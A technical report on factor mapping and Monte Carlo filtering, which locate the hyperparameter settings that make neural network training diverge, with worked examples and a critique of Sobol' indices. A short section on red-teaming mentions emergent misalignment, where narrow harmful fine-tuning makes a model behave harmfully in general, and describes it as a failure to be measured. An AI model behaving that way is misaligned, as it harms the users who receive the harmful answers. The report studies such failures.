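# Factor mapping and regional sensitivity analysis for locating training failures in neural networks

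## What does factor mapping ask about training failures?

Factor mapping is a form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. The analyst picks out the outcomes of interest, often failures, and works back to the inputs that produced them. Suppose a team has trained a neural network 500 times with different settings and recorded each run as a row in a spreadsheet. In 60 of those runs, training diverged, meaning that the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data, climbed and never came back down. The other 440 runs finished normally. The team wants to know which settings were responsible for the 60 failures and at which values those settings become dangerous.

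Answering this requires comparing the 60 bad runs with the 440 healthy ones. For example, 50 of the bad runs might have used a large learning rate. If 365 of the healthy runs did too, the share is 83% in both groups, so the count of 50 is no evidence that a large learning rate makes failure more likely.

### A training run as a function

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that lower the loss. A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before training starts and that the training steps do not adjust. For example, the learning rate scales how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size is the number of training examples used in each step. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It determines the initial weights and the order in which the examples arrive, so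 two runs that differ only in their seed are repeats of the same training setup.

Language models are first pretrained, a long stage in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained weights for a shorter time on a smaller, more specific dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune that uses fewer resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose product is added to the large weight matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

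*Sensitivity Analysis in Practice* (Saltelli, Tarantola and colleagues, 2004) uses "factor" for anything that someone can change in a model before running it, including a switch that selects one model structure over another. In training, an input factor may be a learning rate, a seed, the number of layers, the mixture of training data, or the choice between LoRA and training all the weights.

*Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as a function that takes a configuration of hyperparameters and returns an estimate of the trained model's error on new data. The function usually has no known formula, so the only way to find its value for a configuration is to train a model with it. The inputs can also mix numbers and categories, and some may exist only when another input has a certain value. For instance, a LoRA rank means nothing in a run that trains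 all the weights.

Factor mapping adds one more step. Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_k)$ for the input factors and $f(x)$ for whatever the team records about the run. A stated definition of failure then turns the record into a yes or a no:

$g(x) = 1$ if $f(x)$ meets the definition of failure, and $g(x) = 0$ if it does not.

The failure region is the set of all $x$ for which $g(x) = 1$. If the seed is among the factors, each point either always fails or never does, apart from small irregularities in hardware arithmetic. If the analyst leaves the seed out, the same point may fail on some seeds and not on others, so each point has a failure probability $p$, the share of seeds on which it fails. $p$ also denotes the share of runs that fail in a whole sample, which is 60/500, or 12%, in the team's spreadsheet.

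The analyst has to choose a definition of failure. *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends studying an output that directly addresses the question the model is used to answer, which is often not the raw output. For a model of how a contaminant spreads, that might be the total area where the concentration exceeds a threshold. For the team with 500 runs, the raw output is 500 loss curves, and the output to study is whether each run diverged.

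### Ranking, fixing and mapping

Saltelli and colleagues define sensitivity analysis as the study of how to apportion the uncertainty in a model's output among the sources of uncertainty in its input. The position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis* defines it more loosely, as the study of how a system's inputs relate to its outputs and influence them. The looser definition suits factor mapping better, because an analyst looking for failures is not apportioning uncertainty.

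Analysts use these methods for three common tasks. One is factor prioritisation, or ranking, in which they look for the factor that would reduce the output's variance the most if they could fix it at its true value. This definition comes from models of physical systems, where a quantity such as a growth rate has one true but unknown value. A learning rate has no true value because the team chooses it, so in training a ranking shows which setting to control most tightly to get similar results across runs.

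Factor fixing identifies inputs that an analyst can hold at any value in their range without noticeably reducing the spread of the output. If batch size were one of them, the team could stop varying it and use the computing time elsewhere. Both tasks are still in everyday use. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) call the purposes of sensitivity analysis factor ranking and factor fixing.

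Factor mapping works backward from output to input, which Saltelli and colleagues give as the origin of its name. The analyst sorts the outcomes into two groups, such as above and below a threshold, and looks for the factor most responsible for the split. The online textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* describes the aim as finding which values of the uncertain inputs lead to outputs in a given range. A team needs those values to choose a learning rate, since knowing only that learning rate matters does not tell them which one to use.

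These two tasks, explaining the variation in loss and finding what makes runs fail, can give different answers for the same 500 runs. Diverged runs often have no finite final loss, so the team would probably study the variation using only the 440 runs that finished. Suppose their final losses range from 2.8 to 3.3 and the amount of training data accounts for most of that range. Learning rate explains little of it, because varying the rate within the safe range barely changes the final loss. Now suppose that 55 of the 60 diverged runs had a learning rate above 0.003, compared with only 20 of the healthy runs, and that the amount of data was similar in both groups. Then learning rate explains the failures. A team that mistook the first answer for the second would buy more data and still lose about one run in eight.

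Sobol' indices, the usual tools for the question about variation, give each input a share of the output's variance. The team could include the diverged runs by assigning them a large stand-in loss, but the shares would then depend partly on that arbitrary value.

### From algal blooms to factor mapping

The oldest method of factor mapping comes from environmental modelling in the late 1970s. A green alga, *Cladophora*, was growing to excess in Peel Inlet, part of an estuary in Western Australia, and rotting on the beaches. Peter Young, G. M. Hornberger and R. C. Spear were modelling the problem. They had little more than a year of measurements, most of them monthly, and the biologists on the project disagreed about whether phosphorus or nitrogen was in short supply. Young describes the work in one chapter of the 1983 volume *Uncertainty and Forecasting of Water Quality*, and Hornberger and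 Spear describe it in another.

They had too little data to fit a model in the ordinary way, by searching for the one set of parameters whose output lies closest to the measurements. Beck (1987), in *Water Quality Modeling*, explains that they instead wrote a rough description of what had happened in the inlet and checked whether the model reproduced it. Each set of parameters either passed or failed, and all those that passed were considered equally good.

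The model had 19 uncertain parameters and followed phosphorus through the water, the sediment, the *Cladophora* and the floating algae. Hornberger and Spear set a lower and an upper limit for each parameter and drew values at random between them. They defined the bloom by six conditions, one of which required the alga's peak biomass to be between 1.5 and 10 times its starting value. They ran 626 simulations in about 75 minutes of computer time, and 281 produced the bloom while 345 did not.

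Hornberger and Spear then compared each parameter's values in the 281 runs with its values in the 345, using the Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The parameter for the maximum biomass of *Cladophora* that can photosynthesise at once scored highest, at 0.315. A coefficient for the shade cast by floating algae scored 0.05. Seven of the 19 parameters fell in the lowest class, including those for nutrients arriving from the river and the groundwater, and they took this as a sign that light, not nutrients, might be limiting the alga's growth. Even 0.315 is a modest gap, so no single parameter decided whether a bloom occurred.

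Young, writing about the same 626 simulations, put more weight on the river as the source that replenishes the sediment's phosphorus. He also called the method a "hypothesis-generating device", which seems about right. The comparison gave the field team a list of things worth measuring next, but it could not establish how the real estuary worked.

Hornberger and Spear set out the general procedure in *Approach to the preliminary analysis of environmental systems* (1981). It soon had several names. Beck called it the "Hornberger-Spear-Young algorithm", while admitting that it was not really an algorithm. The name that lasted is regional (or regionalised) sensitivity analysis. It is "regional" because it covers the whole range of settings that the analyst considers possible, whereas a local analysis covers only small changes around one reference setting. By the time of Beck's review, other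 researchers had applied the approach to phosphorus in Lake Balaton, a pesticide in fresh water and algae in the Thames basin.

A group at the Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, brought it to a wider audience. Saltelli and colleagues (2004) listed factor mapping among the standard settings for a sensitivity analysis and devoted much of a chapter to the Hornberger and Spear method. *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) has a full chapter on factor mapping, written with Young.

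The older literature sorts runs into "behavioural" and "non-behavioural", but papers differ on whether the behavioural runs are the good ones. At Peel Inlet, "the behaviour" was the unwanted bloom. *Factor Mapping and Metamodelling* (Ratto, Pagano and Young, 2007) uses "behavioural" for the good runs. One of its examples resembles a diverging training run. A controller has to hold a chemical reactor at a set temperature, but with badly chosen control gains (the strengths of its corrections) the reactor starts to oscillate and does not settle. Ratto, Pagano and Young sampled two gains between 0 and 10 and labelled a run behavioural if the reactor was stable. The Smirnov statistic was 0.84 for the gain that responds to the current temperature error and 0.19 for the gain that responds to the accumulated error. From here on, this report calls runs "failing" if they meet a stated definition of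 failure and "non-failing" otherwise, whatever terms the original paper used.

Moving the method from estuaries to neural networks changes the economics. A Peel Inlet simulation took about seven seconds, and training a large model can take weeks. In exchange, the analyst loses one worry that Hornberger and Spear had, which was whether the model resembled the estuary at all. A training run is the system under study, not a simulation of it. (Whether a map drawn with small networks holds for large ones is another matter.)

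Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine learning developed largely independently of sensitivity analysis and reinvented parts of it. The hyperparameter studies they cite explain variation in how well the trained model performs. Most of what researchers know about failing runs comes from experiments not designed as factor mapping.

### Settings and prompts

Red-teamers also search for failures, but they start from a finished model and look for prompts that make it give dangerous instructions or false answers. The weights stay fixed, the input is text, and one trial takes seconds. When an analyst maps training settings, one trial is an entire training run, and the failure is in the run or the model it produces.

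Prompts are still used to measure whether a model has failed. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. An analyst might ask each fine-tuned model the same 200 questions and count it as failing if more than 5% of its answers are harmful. Because every model gets the same questions, the difference between a model that fails and one that doesn't must come from the data, the learning rate, the seed or some other factor in the training. But the questions and the 5% limit are part of the definition of failure, so some models would be classified differently with a different set of questions.

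## How does Monte Carlo filtering work?

Monte Carlo filtering is another name for the method used at Peel Inlet. Once a team has defined failure, the analyst trains networks at random settings, sorts the settings into failing and non-failing groups, and compares the groups, first one input at a time and then in pairs. Divergence is an output that is binary or depends on a threshold, and Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, describe the method as especially useful for such outputs.

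### Drawing and labelling the runs

The results depend on the ranges sampled, and Hornberger and Spear warned that their ranking of the Peel Inlet parameters held only within the limits they had set. For a learning rate, an analyst would usually sample the logarithm uniformly, so that the interval from 0.001 to 0.01 gets as many runs as the one from 0.01 to 0.1.

Each run draws new values for all the inputs at once. Kozlova and Yeomans point out that changing one setting at a time from a working configuration cannot pick up joint effects. Suppose a network diverges only when a high learning rate is combined with a short warm-up, the opening phase in which the rate climbs from near zero. An analyst who starts with a low learning rate and a long warm-up and changes only one of them will never see a failure.

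Random draws tend to leave clumps and gaps. Quasi-random sequences cover the ranges more evenly because they place each new point with regard to the earlier ones. The best known are Sobol' sequences, which are different from Sobol' indices. A full grid would leave no gaps larger than its spacing, but six inputs at ten values each would need a million runs.

*Matlab/R workflows to assess critical choices in Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Noacco, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2019) notes that Monte Carlo filtering, unlike some other methods of sensitivity analysis, does not need a specially designed sample. A team could therefore reuse the runs from an old random search over hyperparameters, as long as the search drew its settings independently and did not steer towards good results.

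The label can depend on several conditions at once, as it did for the algal bloom. The choice of output also affects which inputs rank highest. Noacco and colleagues ran a model of rainfall and streamflow for a river basin in Mississippi. The parameters that route water to the stream mattered most when the output was the root mean squared error of the predicted flow, while the soil-moisture parameters mattered most when it was the model's average bias.

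### The gap between two curves

For each input, the analyst draws two cumulative curves. $F(x \mid \text{fail})$ is the share of failing runs in which the input was at or below $x$, and $F(x \mid \text{no fail})$ is the same share among the non-failing runs. In symbols, the Smirnov statistic is

$$D = \sup_x \left| F(x \mid \text{fail}) - F(x \mid \text{no fail}) \right|$$

Here "sup" can be read as "the largest value over all $x$". In the spreadsheet of 500 runs, 5 of the 60 diverged runs and 420 of the 440 healthy runs had a learning rate of 0.003 or less. These shares are 0.083 and 0.955, so the gap at 0.003 is 0.87. $D$ for the learning rate is therefore at least 0.87, and it is larger if the gap is wider at another rate.

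The same number comes out of a comparison between the failing runs and the whole sample. The whole sample is a mixture of the two groups, so its cumulative curve is

$$F(x) = p\,F(x \mid \text{fail}) + (1-p)\,F(x \mid \text{no fail}).$$

Subtracting this from $F(x \mid \text{fail})$ gives

$$F(x \mid \text{fail}) - F(x) = (1-p)\left[F(x \mid \text{fail}) - F(x \mid \text{no fail})\right],$$

and therefore

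$$D = \frac{\sup_x \left| F(x \mid \text{fail}) - F(x) \right|}{1-p}.$$

In the spreadsheet, 425 of the 500 runs (0.85) had a rate of 0.003 or less. Subtracting the fraction for the failing runs gives 0.85 − 0.083 = 0.767, and dividing that by 0.88 gives 0.87 again.

Researchers use both comparisons. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, trace the comparison of failing with non-failing runs to a 1980 paper by Spear and Hornberger, and describe a 2014 thesis by Lemaître that compares the failing runs with the original distribution. Lemaître's version gives a smaller distance because it multiplies the distance by $1-p$, but this factor is the same for every input, so the ranking does not change. The ranking can change with a different measure of distance. Lemaître tried two, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling, which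 add up the differences along the whole curve instead of taking the largest one.

Raguet and Marrel consider $D$ poorly suited to categorical inputs. A cumulative curve requires ordered values, but three optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates) have no natural order, so $D$ can change if the analyst lists them differently. It is simpler to compare each optimiser's share of the failing runs with its share of the other runs.

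Outcomes can also fall into more than two groups, such as runs that trained smoothly, runs that spiked and recovered, and runs that diverged. The analyst can then compute $D$ for every pair of groups and take the average or the maximum. Babich Morrow, in *Student perspectives*, does this for a model with three possible outputs and gets an average $D$ of 0.55 for one input and 0.16 for another.

### From the curves to a risk at each value

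$D$ ranks the inputs but gives no failure probability at any particular value. Bayes' rule does. Write $f(x)$ for the density of an input in the whole sample, which is how thickly the runs lie around $x$, and $f(x \mid \text{fail})$ for its density among the failing runs. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, use the rule in the form

$$P(\text{fail} \mid x) = p\,\frac{f(x \mid \text{fail})}{f(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{f(x \mid \text{fail})}{f(x)} = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid x)}{p}.$$

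A ratio of 2 at some value means that runs with that value fail twice as often as the average run. In the spreadsheet, rates above 0.003 account for 55 of the 60 failing runs (92%) but only 75 of all 500 runs (15%), which gives a ratio of 6.1. Multiplying the overall failure rate of 12% by 6.1 gives 73%, which matches the 55 failures among those 75 runs.

The estimate needs no extra runs. Straub and colleagues took 947 failing samples left over from an ordinary Monte Carlo study, smoothed their histogram into a density, and used the resulting curve to make decisions. In one example, a structure has a 0.74% chance of failing, and a failure costs 100 times as much as a replacement. Replacement pays only if the chance of failure exceeds 1%, so the owner should leave the structure alone unless a measurement puts one of the inputs at a value where the curve is above 1%.

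The failing curve climbs faster than the curve for the whole sample where the ratio is above 1, and more slowly where it is below 1. An analyst therefore looks for the stretches where the failing curve is steep. If it climbs mostly at the right-hand end, high values are risky, and if it climbs mostly at the left-hand end, low values are risky. If it is steep at both ends and flat in the middle, both extremes are risky. If it is steep only in the middle, middling values are risky.

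Ratto and colleagues set this as an exercise, with a made-up function of four inputs. Three of them show, in turn, the high-value, extreme-value and middle-value patterns, with $D$ of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.23. The fourth has a small effect on the output, and its two curves nearly coincide, with $D$ of 0.044. If the analyst samples an input evenly over its range, the curve for the whole sample is a straight line, which gives a quick visual check. *Calibration of stress-jump conditions for arbitrary flow directions in fluid-porous systems* (2026) applies this check to a model of fluid flowing past a porous material, taking a straight curve to indicate low sensitivity and other shapes to indicate sensitivity.

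$D$ can differ between these patterns even when the input decides every outcome and the same share of runs fails. For an input sampled evenly from −1 to 1, $D$ is 1 if runs fail exactly when the input is above 0. If they fail exactly when it is below −0.5 or above 0.5, half the runs fail as before, but $D$ is only 0.5 because the failures are split between the two ends. A learning rate that ruins training when it is either too low or too high would get a lower score for the same reason, so the curves are worth checking as well as the score.

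### A worked example: gradient descent on a parabola

About the simplest training problem that can diverge has a single weight $w$ and the loss $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, a parabola with curvature $\lambda$. The slope at $w$ is $\lambda w$. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the learning rate $\eta$, so each step turns $w$ into

$$w - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w.$$

After $t$ steps the weight is $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ times its starting value, a result that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also derives. If $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2, the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is between −1 and 1, and the weight shrinks towards the minimum at 0. If $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, the factor is below −1, and every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 30$, the factor is −2. A weight that starts at 1 goes to −2,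 then 4, then −8, and the loss quadruples at each step.

The threshold carries over to quadratic losses with many weights. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that such a loss splits into separate one-dimensional parabolas, so the one with the largest curvature sets the limit on the learning rate. In their example, the curvatures are 20 and 1, so the limit is 2/20 = 0.1, and gradient descent converges at a learning rate of 0.09 and diverges at 0.11. *Convexity of Optimization Curves* (2025) proves that this range is exact, in that the loss never rises from one step to the next up to the limit and may diverge beyond it. So $\lambda$ stands in for a network's sharpness, which is its largest curvature. The comparison is imperfect, since Cohen and colleagues found that real networks usually do not diverge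 as soon as they cross the limit, but an example with a known answer is useful for checking what the method recovers.

We draw $\log_{10}\eta$ uniformly between −3 and 0, so $\eta$ runs from 0.001 to 1, and $\log_{10}\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 3, so $\lambda$ runs from 1 to 1,000. Nobody sets the curvature $\lambda$ directly in a real network, but here we treat it as an input like any other. We also add a third input $z$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that the update never uses. We start every run at $w = 1$ and count it as failing if it diverges.

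A run fails when $\log_{10}\eta + \log_{10}\lambda > \log_{10}2 \approx 0.301$. Plotted on the two logarithms, the sample fills a square with sides of length 3, and the failures fill a right-angled triangle in the corner where both inputs are large. Its two short sides have length 3 − 0.301 = 2.699, so

$$p = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2.699^2}{3^2} \approx 0.405.$$

At a fixed learning rate, the failing runs are those with $\log_{10}\lambda$ above $0.301 - \log_{10}\eta$. As a share of the range, that is

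$$P(\text{fail} \mid \eta) = \frac{2.699 + \log_{10}\eta}{3}$$

for $\eta$ of at least 0.002. Below that it is 0, because even the largest curvature, 1,000, cannot push $\eta\lambda$ past 2. The failing runs' cumulative curve is $\left[(2.699+\log_{10}\eta)/2.699\right]^2$, and the mixture formula then gives the curve for the non-failing runs.

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Runs at this rate that fail | Failing runs at or below it | Non-failing runs at or below it | Gap (points) |
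|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 17 |
| 0.02 | 33% | 14% | 64% | 50 |
| 0.033 | 41% | 20% | 71% | 51 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 55% | 92% | 37 |
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gap widens as long as runs fail less often than average and narrows once they fail more often, so it peaks where $P(\text{fail} \mid \eta) = p$. Solving for that gives $\eta \approx 0.033$. At this rate the cumulative share is 0.505 in the whole sample and 0.202 among failures. The difference is 0.303, and dividing by $1-p = 0.595$ gives $D \approx 0.51$. The problem is symmetrical in the two logarithms, so $\lambda$ also has $D \approx 0.51$, with the peak at about 33. For $z$ the curves coincide and $D = 0$. (In a real sample of 1,000 runs, chance alone would typically give $z$ a $D$ of about 0.05, which is why analysts add a significance test.)

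About 41% of runs with a learning rate of 0.033 diverge, so the peak there is not a safety limit. In this sample, all runs avoid failure only at learning rates of 0.002 and below.

Neither curve shows the rule that decides the outcome, so the analyst examines pairs of inputs. Ratto and colleagues compute the correlation between every two inputs within one group of runs and plot the pairs whose correlation is notably strong. In the whole sample, $\log_{10}\eta$ and $\log_{10}\lambda$ are independent. Among the failures, their correlation is −0.5, because a run with a low learning rate can fail only if its curvature is high. This value follows from the triangle. Rescaling its short sides to length 1 and measuring both inputs from the right-angled corner gives each input a variance of 1/18 and the pair a covariance of −1/36, so their correlation is −1/2.

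The plot shows the triangle, whose sloping edge is the line $\eta\lambda = 2$. The correlation cannot replace the plot, because it is about −0.48 among the non-failing runs too. It indicates that the two inputs act together, but not on which side of the line runs fail.

Ratto and colleagues get the same shape in two examples. The first is the toy condition $X_1 + X_2 > 1$, which gave a correlation of −0.45 in their sample. The second is a small model in which inflation depends partly on its past value and partly on its expected future value. This model has a unique stable solution when the two weights add up to less than 1. The weights had a correlation of −0.51 in the stable runs, and the model's two other inputs had no detectable effect.

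Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the boundary $\eta\lambda = 2$ becomes a straight line. On ordinary axes it is a hyperbola, which is harder to recognise in a cloud of points. As a rule of thumb, Ratto and colleagues say that a negative correlation suggests two inputs combine as a sum or a product, and a positive one suggests a difference or a quotient. Some combinations do not show up in $D$, so an input with a score of 0 can still affect the outcome.

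### A test with a known boundary: the chemical reactor

The same kind of check is possible on a less artificial system, a temperature-controlled reactor that Ratto and colleagues studied. For each sampled pair of control gains, they linearised the reactor's equations around the set temperature and computed three eigenvalues, which determine whether a small disturbance grows or dies away. They counted a run as stable if all three eigenvalues had negative real parts.

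The two scores were 0.84 for the gain on the current error and 0.19 for the gain on the accumulated error, and the curves show where in each gain's range the unstable runs fell. The unstable runs' curve for the first gain reached 100% at a value of about 5, so above 5 the reactor was stable whatever the other gain was. Small values of the second gain were more often stable, but there was no similar cut-off, because stable and unstable runs both covered its full range from 0 to 10.

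Other researchers had already derived this reactor's stability boundary analytically. Ratto and colleagues plotted the stable runs against the two gains, using only each run's label, stable or unstable, and the edge of the cloud matched the analytic curve exactly. This was a favourable case because there were only two inputs and each test took almost no computing time. Mapping training settings at the same density would require a training run for each point.

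They then made the physical parameters uncertain too, including the reaction's rate constants, the heat transfer to the coolant and the temperature rise the reaction can cause. The gains still had the highest scores, with $D$ of 0.82 and 0.18, and none of the four physical parameters scored above 0.064. Yet these parameters blurred the boundary, and some unstable runs now lay on the side that the analytic curve, computed for the reactor's nominal values, marked as stable. Ratto and colleagues suggested keeping the first gain above 6 instead of 5, and the second below 4. An input with a score close to 0 can still affect how much safety margin to leave.

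## Why can variance-based sensitivity measures mislead about failures?

Monte Carlo filtering compares two groups of runs, whereas Sobol' indices, the best-known measures in sensitivity analysis, divide the variance of an output among the inputs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) attributes their wide use to their flexibility and intuitive interpretation. In the gradient-descent example, the learning rate scores only 0.0014 out of 1 on one of the two standard indices, although a team computing them from final losses would probably expect a high score for a learning rate that makes runs diverge.

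### First-order and total indices

Take an output $Y$ that depends on several independent inputs. To get the first-order index of an input $X_i$, the analyst holds $X_i$ at one value, averages $Y$ over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of $X_i$. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the variance of $Y$:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

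The total index also counts everything that $X_i$ does in combination with other inputs. Write $X_{\sim i}$ for all the inputs except $X_i$. Then

$$T_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_{\sim i}]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

which is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every input except $X_i$ is fixed.

*Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection* (Spagnol, Le Riche and Da Veiga, 2018) uses the function $X_1 + 2X_2$, with both inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10. Doubling an input quadruples its variance, so the first-order indices are 1/5 and 4/5. The total indices are the same because the inputs do not interact. For the product $X_1X_2$ on the same ranges, both first-order indices are 0 because the product averages 0 whatever value either input is fixed at. Both total indices are 1 because all the variance comes from the interaction.

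The two indices work very well for ranking inputs and for deciding which ones to fix. $S_i$ is the share of the variance that an analyst could expect to remove by fixing $X_i$, and an input with a total index of 0 can be fixed anywhere in its range. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026) describes a typical use, in which engineers computed total indices for 18 uncertain inputs to a satellite design to filter out the ones that hardly mattered. The standard estimator needs two independent samples and a set of recombinations of them, which in this case required 1,000 × (18 + 2) = 20,000 model runs. A team training neural networks could rarely do that many runs, and it could not reuse the runs from an old random search.

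### The final loss after 100 steps

Each step in the example multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the loss after 100 steps is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{200}.$$

The largest possible loss is about $4\times10^{602}$, at $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$. The loss falls extremely fast away from this point. For example, lowering the learning rate by 1% divides it by 7.5.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the distances of $\log_{10}\eta$ and $\log_{10}\lambda$ below their maximum values, so that each is uniform between 0 and 3. Near the worst corner, $\eta\lambda$ is so large that subtracting it from 1 makes little difference, and

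$$L \approx L_{\max}\,e^{-ku}\,e^{-kv}, \qquad k \approx 200\ln 10 \approx 461.$$

The loss is then a product of two factors with the same distribution. Each has a mean of about $1/(3k)$ and a mean square of about $1/(6k)$. Let $\rho$ be the squared mean divided by the mean square, which is $2/(3k)$, or about 0.00145. Putting this into the definitions gives

$$S_\eta \approx S_\lambda \approx \frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho} \approx 0.0014, \qquad T_\eta \approx T_\lambda \approx \frac{1}{1+\rho} \approx 0.999.$$

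These values are correct. A run needs both inputs almost exactly at their maximum to reach one of the enormous losses that make up the variance, so neither input accounts for much by itself. But about 99% of the variance comes from runs with $\eta\lambda$ above roughly 983, which are about 3 runs in a million, whereas 40% of all runs diverge. The indices therefore describe differences among extremely large losses rather than whether a run diverges. They also depend on the number of training steps. After 1,000 steps instead of 100, $k$ is ten times larger and each first-order index falls to 0.00014, although the same runs diverge.

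An ordinary sample would not recover even these values. Among 1,000 runs, the highest $\eta\lambda$ is typically about 770, and that run's loss is about 22 orders of magnitude below the maximum. Its loss is also usually several orders of magnitude above the second-largest in the sample, so this one run accounts for nearly all the variance. Suppose the analyst sorts the runs by learning rate into 20 bins of 50, averages the loss in each bin, and divides the variance of the averages by the variance of the losses. The result is 19/999, or 0.019, whichever bin contains the dominant run. Sorting by $\lambda$ gives the same result, as does sorting by $z$, the input that the update never uses.

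On a real computer, the calculation would fail before that point. *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013) notes that Sobol' indices are well defined when the output is square-integrable (its mean square is finite) and its variance is not zero. Double-precision numbers stop at about $10^{308}$, and roughly 12% of the runs in the example exceed that limit and return infinity. In single precision, which stops at about $10^{38}$, 37% of the runs do. Once a column contains an infinite value, its variance is undefined.

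### Trying to repair the output

Dropping the diverged runs makes the variance finite, but the variance then no longer has anything to do with failure. Raguet and Marrel call an analysis restricted to one region of the output "conditional" and distinguish it from "target" sensitivity analysis, which measures how inputs influence whether the output falls in a critical region.

Ranking inputs by their influence on whether a run fails can give the opposite order to ranking them by their influence on the output within failing runs. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2019) gives a small example with two inputs, $X_1$ and the more variable $X_2$. The output is $X_1$ when $X_1$ is at most 3, and $X_1 + |X_2|$ otherwise. A run fails when its output exceeds 3, so only $X_1$ determines whether it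 fails. Within the failing runs, however, the output depends mostly on $X_2$, which scores 0.77 on the paper's measure of dependence, compared with 0.08 for $X_1$.

In the gradient-descent example, a few runs still dominate the variance after the diverging runs are dropped. Among the runs that converge, over 99% of the variance in the final loss comes from the 0.2% with $\eta\lambda$ between 1.98 and 2, which were still converging when training ended. Dropping runs also makes $\eta$ and $\lambda$ dependent, so their Sobol' indices no longer divide the variance into separate shares.

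Clipping keeps every run and replaces any loss above a cap with the cap. Suppose the 440 healthy losses in the spreadsheet of 500 runs lie evenly between 2.8 and 3.3. If clipping sets the loss of the 60 diverged runs to 3.5, the difference between diverged and healthy runs accounts for 54% of the variance. If it sets their loss to 10, the difference accounts for more than 99%. Spagnol and colleagues object to a similar method, which sets the output to a constant outside the region of interest, because the choice of constant affects the indices.

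Taking the logarithm of a skewed output often helps, but it can also change which inputs look influential. In *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models*, Andalibi, Bowen and colleagues (2019) simulated the growth of nanoparticles in a solution. The particles' edge length had a skewness of 30 (a symmetrical distribution has 0), and even with 288,000 runs, the confidence intervals of its total sensitivity indices overlapped significantly. Taking the logarithm made the intervals very narrow. But three inputs that had affected edge length almost entirely through interactions now looked much less influential, because the logarithm had weakened those interactions. For another output, the particles' surface area, the logarithm split the distribution into several peaks and widened the intervals.

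Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, found the same trade-off in their numerical experiments. Transforming the output can make an estimate converge when it otherwise would not, but the result may mislead if the measure changes under the transformation, as Sobol' indices do. The change may be small when the output is well behaved. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015) analyses a groundwater model whose output has a standard deviation of about half its mean, and states that the indices should show similar trends whether or not the output is log-transformed. That expectation does not extend to losses that span hundreds of orders of magnitude.

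The last repair replaces the loss with a label that is 1 if the run diverges and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows how the choice of output affects the indices in the gradient-descent example. The values for $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are equal or nearly equal.

| Output | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.0014 | 0.999 |
| Loss capped at $10^{300}$ | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Loss capped at one million | 0.33 | 0.67 |
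| Logarithm of the loss | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Logarithm of 1 + the loss | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Pass/fail label | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A cap of one million works well only because it nearly turns the loss into the label. Almost all the diverged runs are above the cap, and the converged runs are close to 0 by comparison. With a cap of $10^{300}$, the analyst is in effect studying a smaller failure region, with $\eta\lambda$ above about 32. The two logarithms differ because a plain logarithm gives the gap between $10^{-300}$ and $10^{-100}$ the same weight as the gap between $10^{100}$ and $10^{300}$, although both of the smaller losses are excellent results. Adding 1 before taking the logarithm removes the first gap. The difference is a problem because an analyst could defend either version.

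Spagnol and colleagues point out that, once failure is defined, the label does not change under any rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs, as long as the threshold is rescaled too. No single run can dominate the label's variance. With 1,000 runs and 20 bins, the estimate would be about 0.34 for $\eta$ and about 0.02 for $z$, so it is easy to see that $z$ is the useless input.

### The link to Monte Carlo filtering

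The label's indices follow from quantities that Monte Carlo filtering already provides. The average of a label of zeros and ones is a failure probability, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The first-order index is therefore

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(P(\text{fail} \mid X_i)\right)}{p(1-p)}.$$

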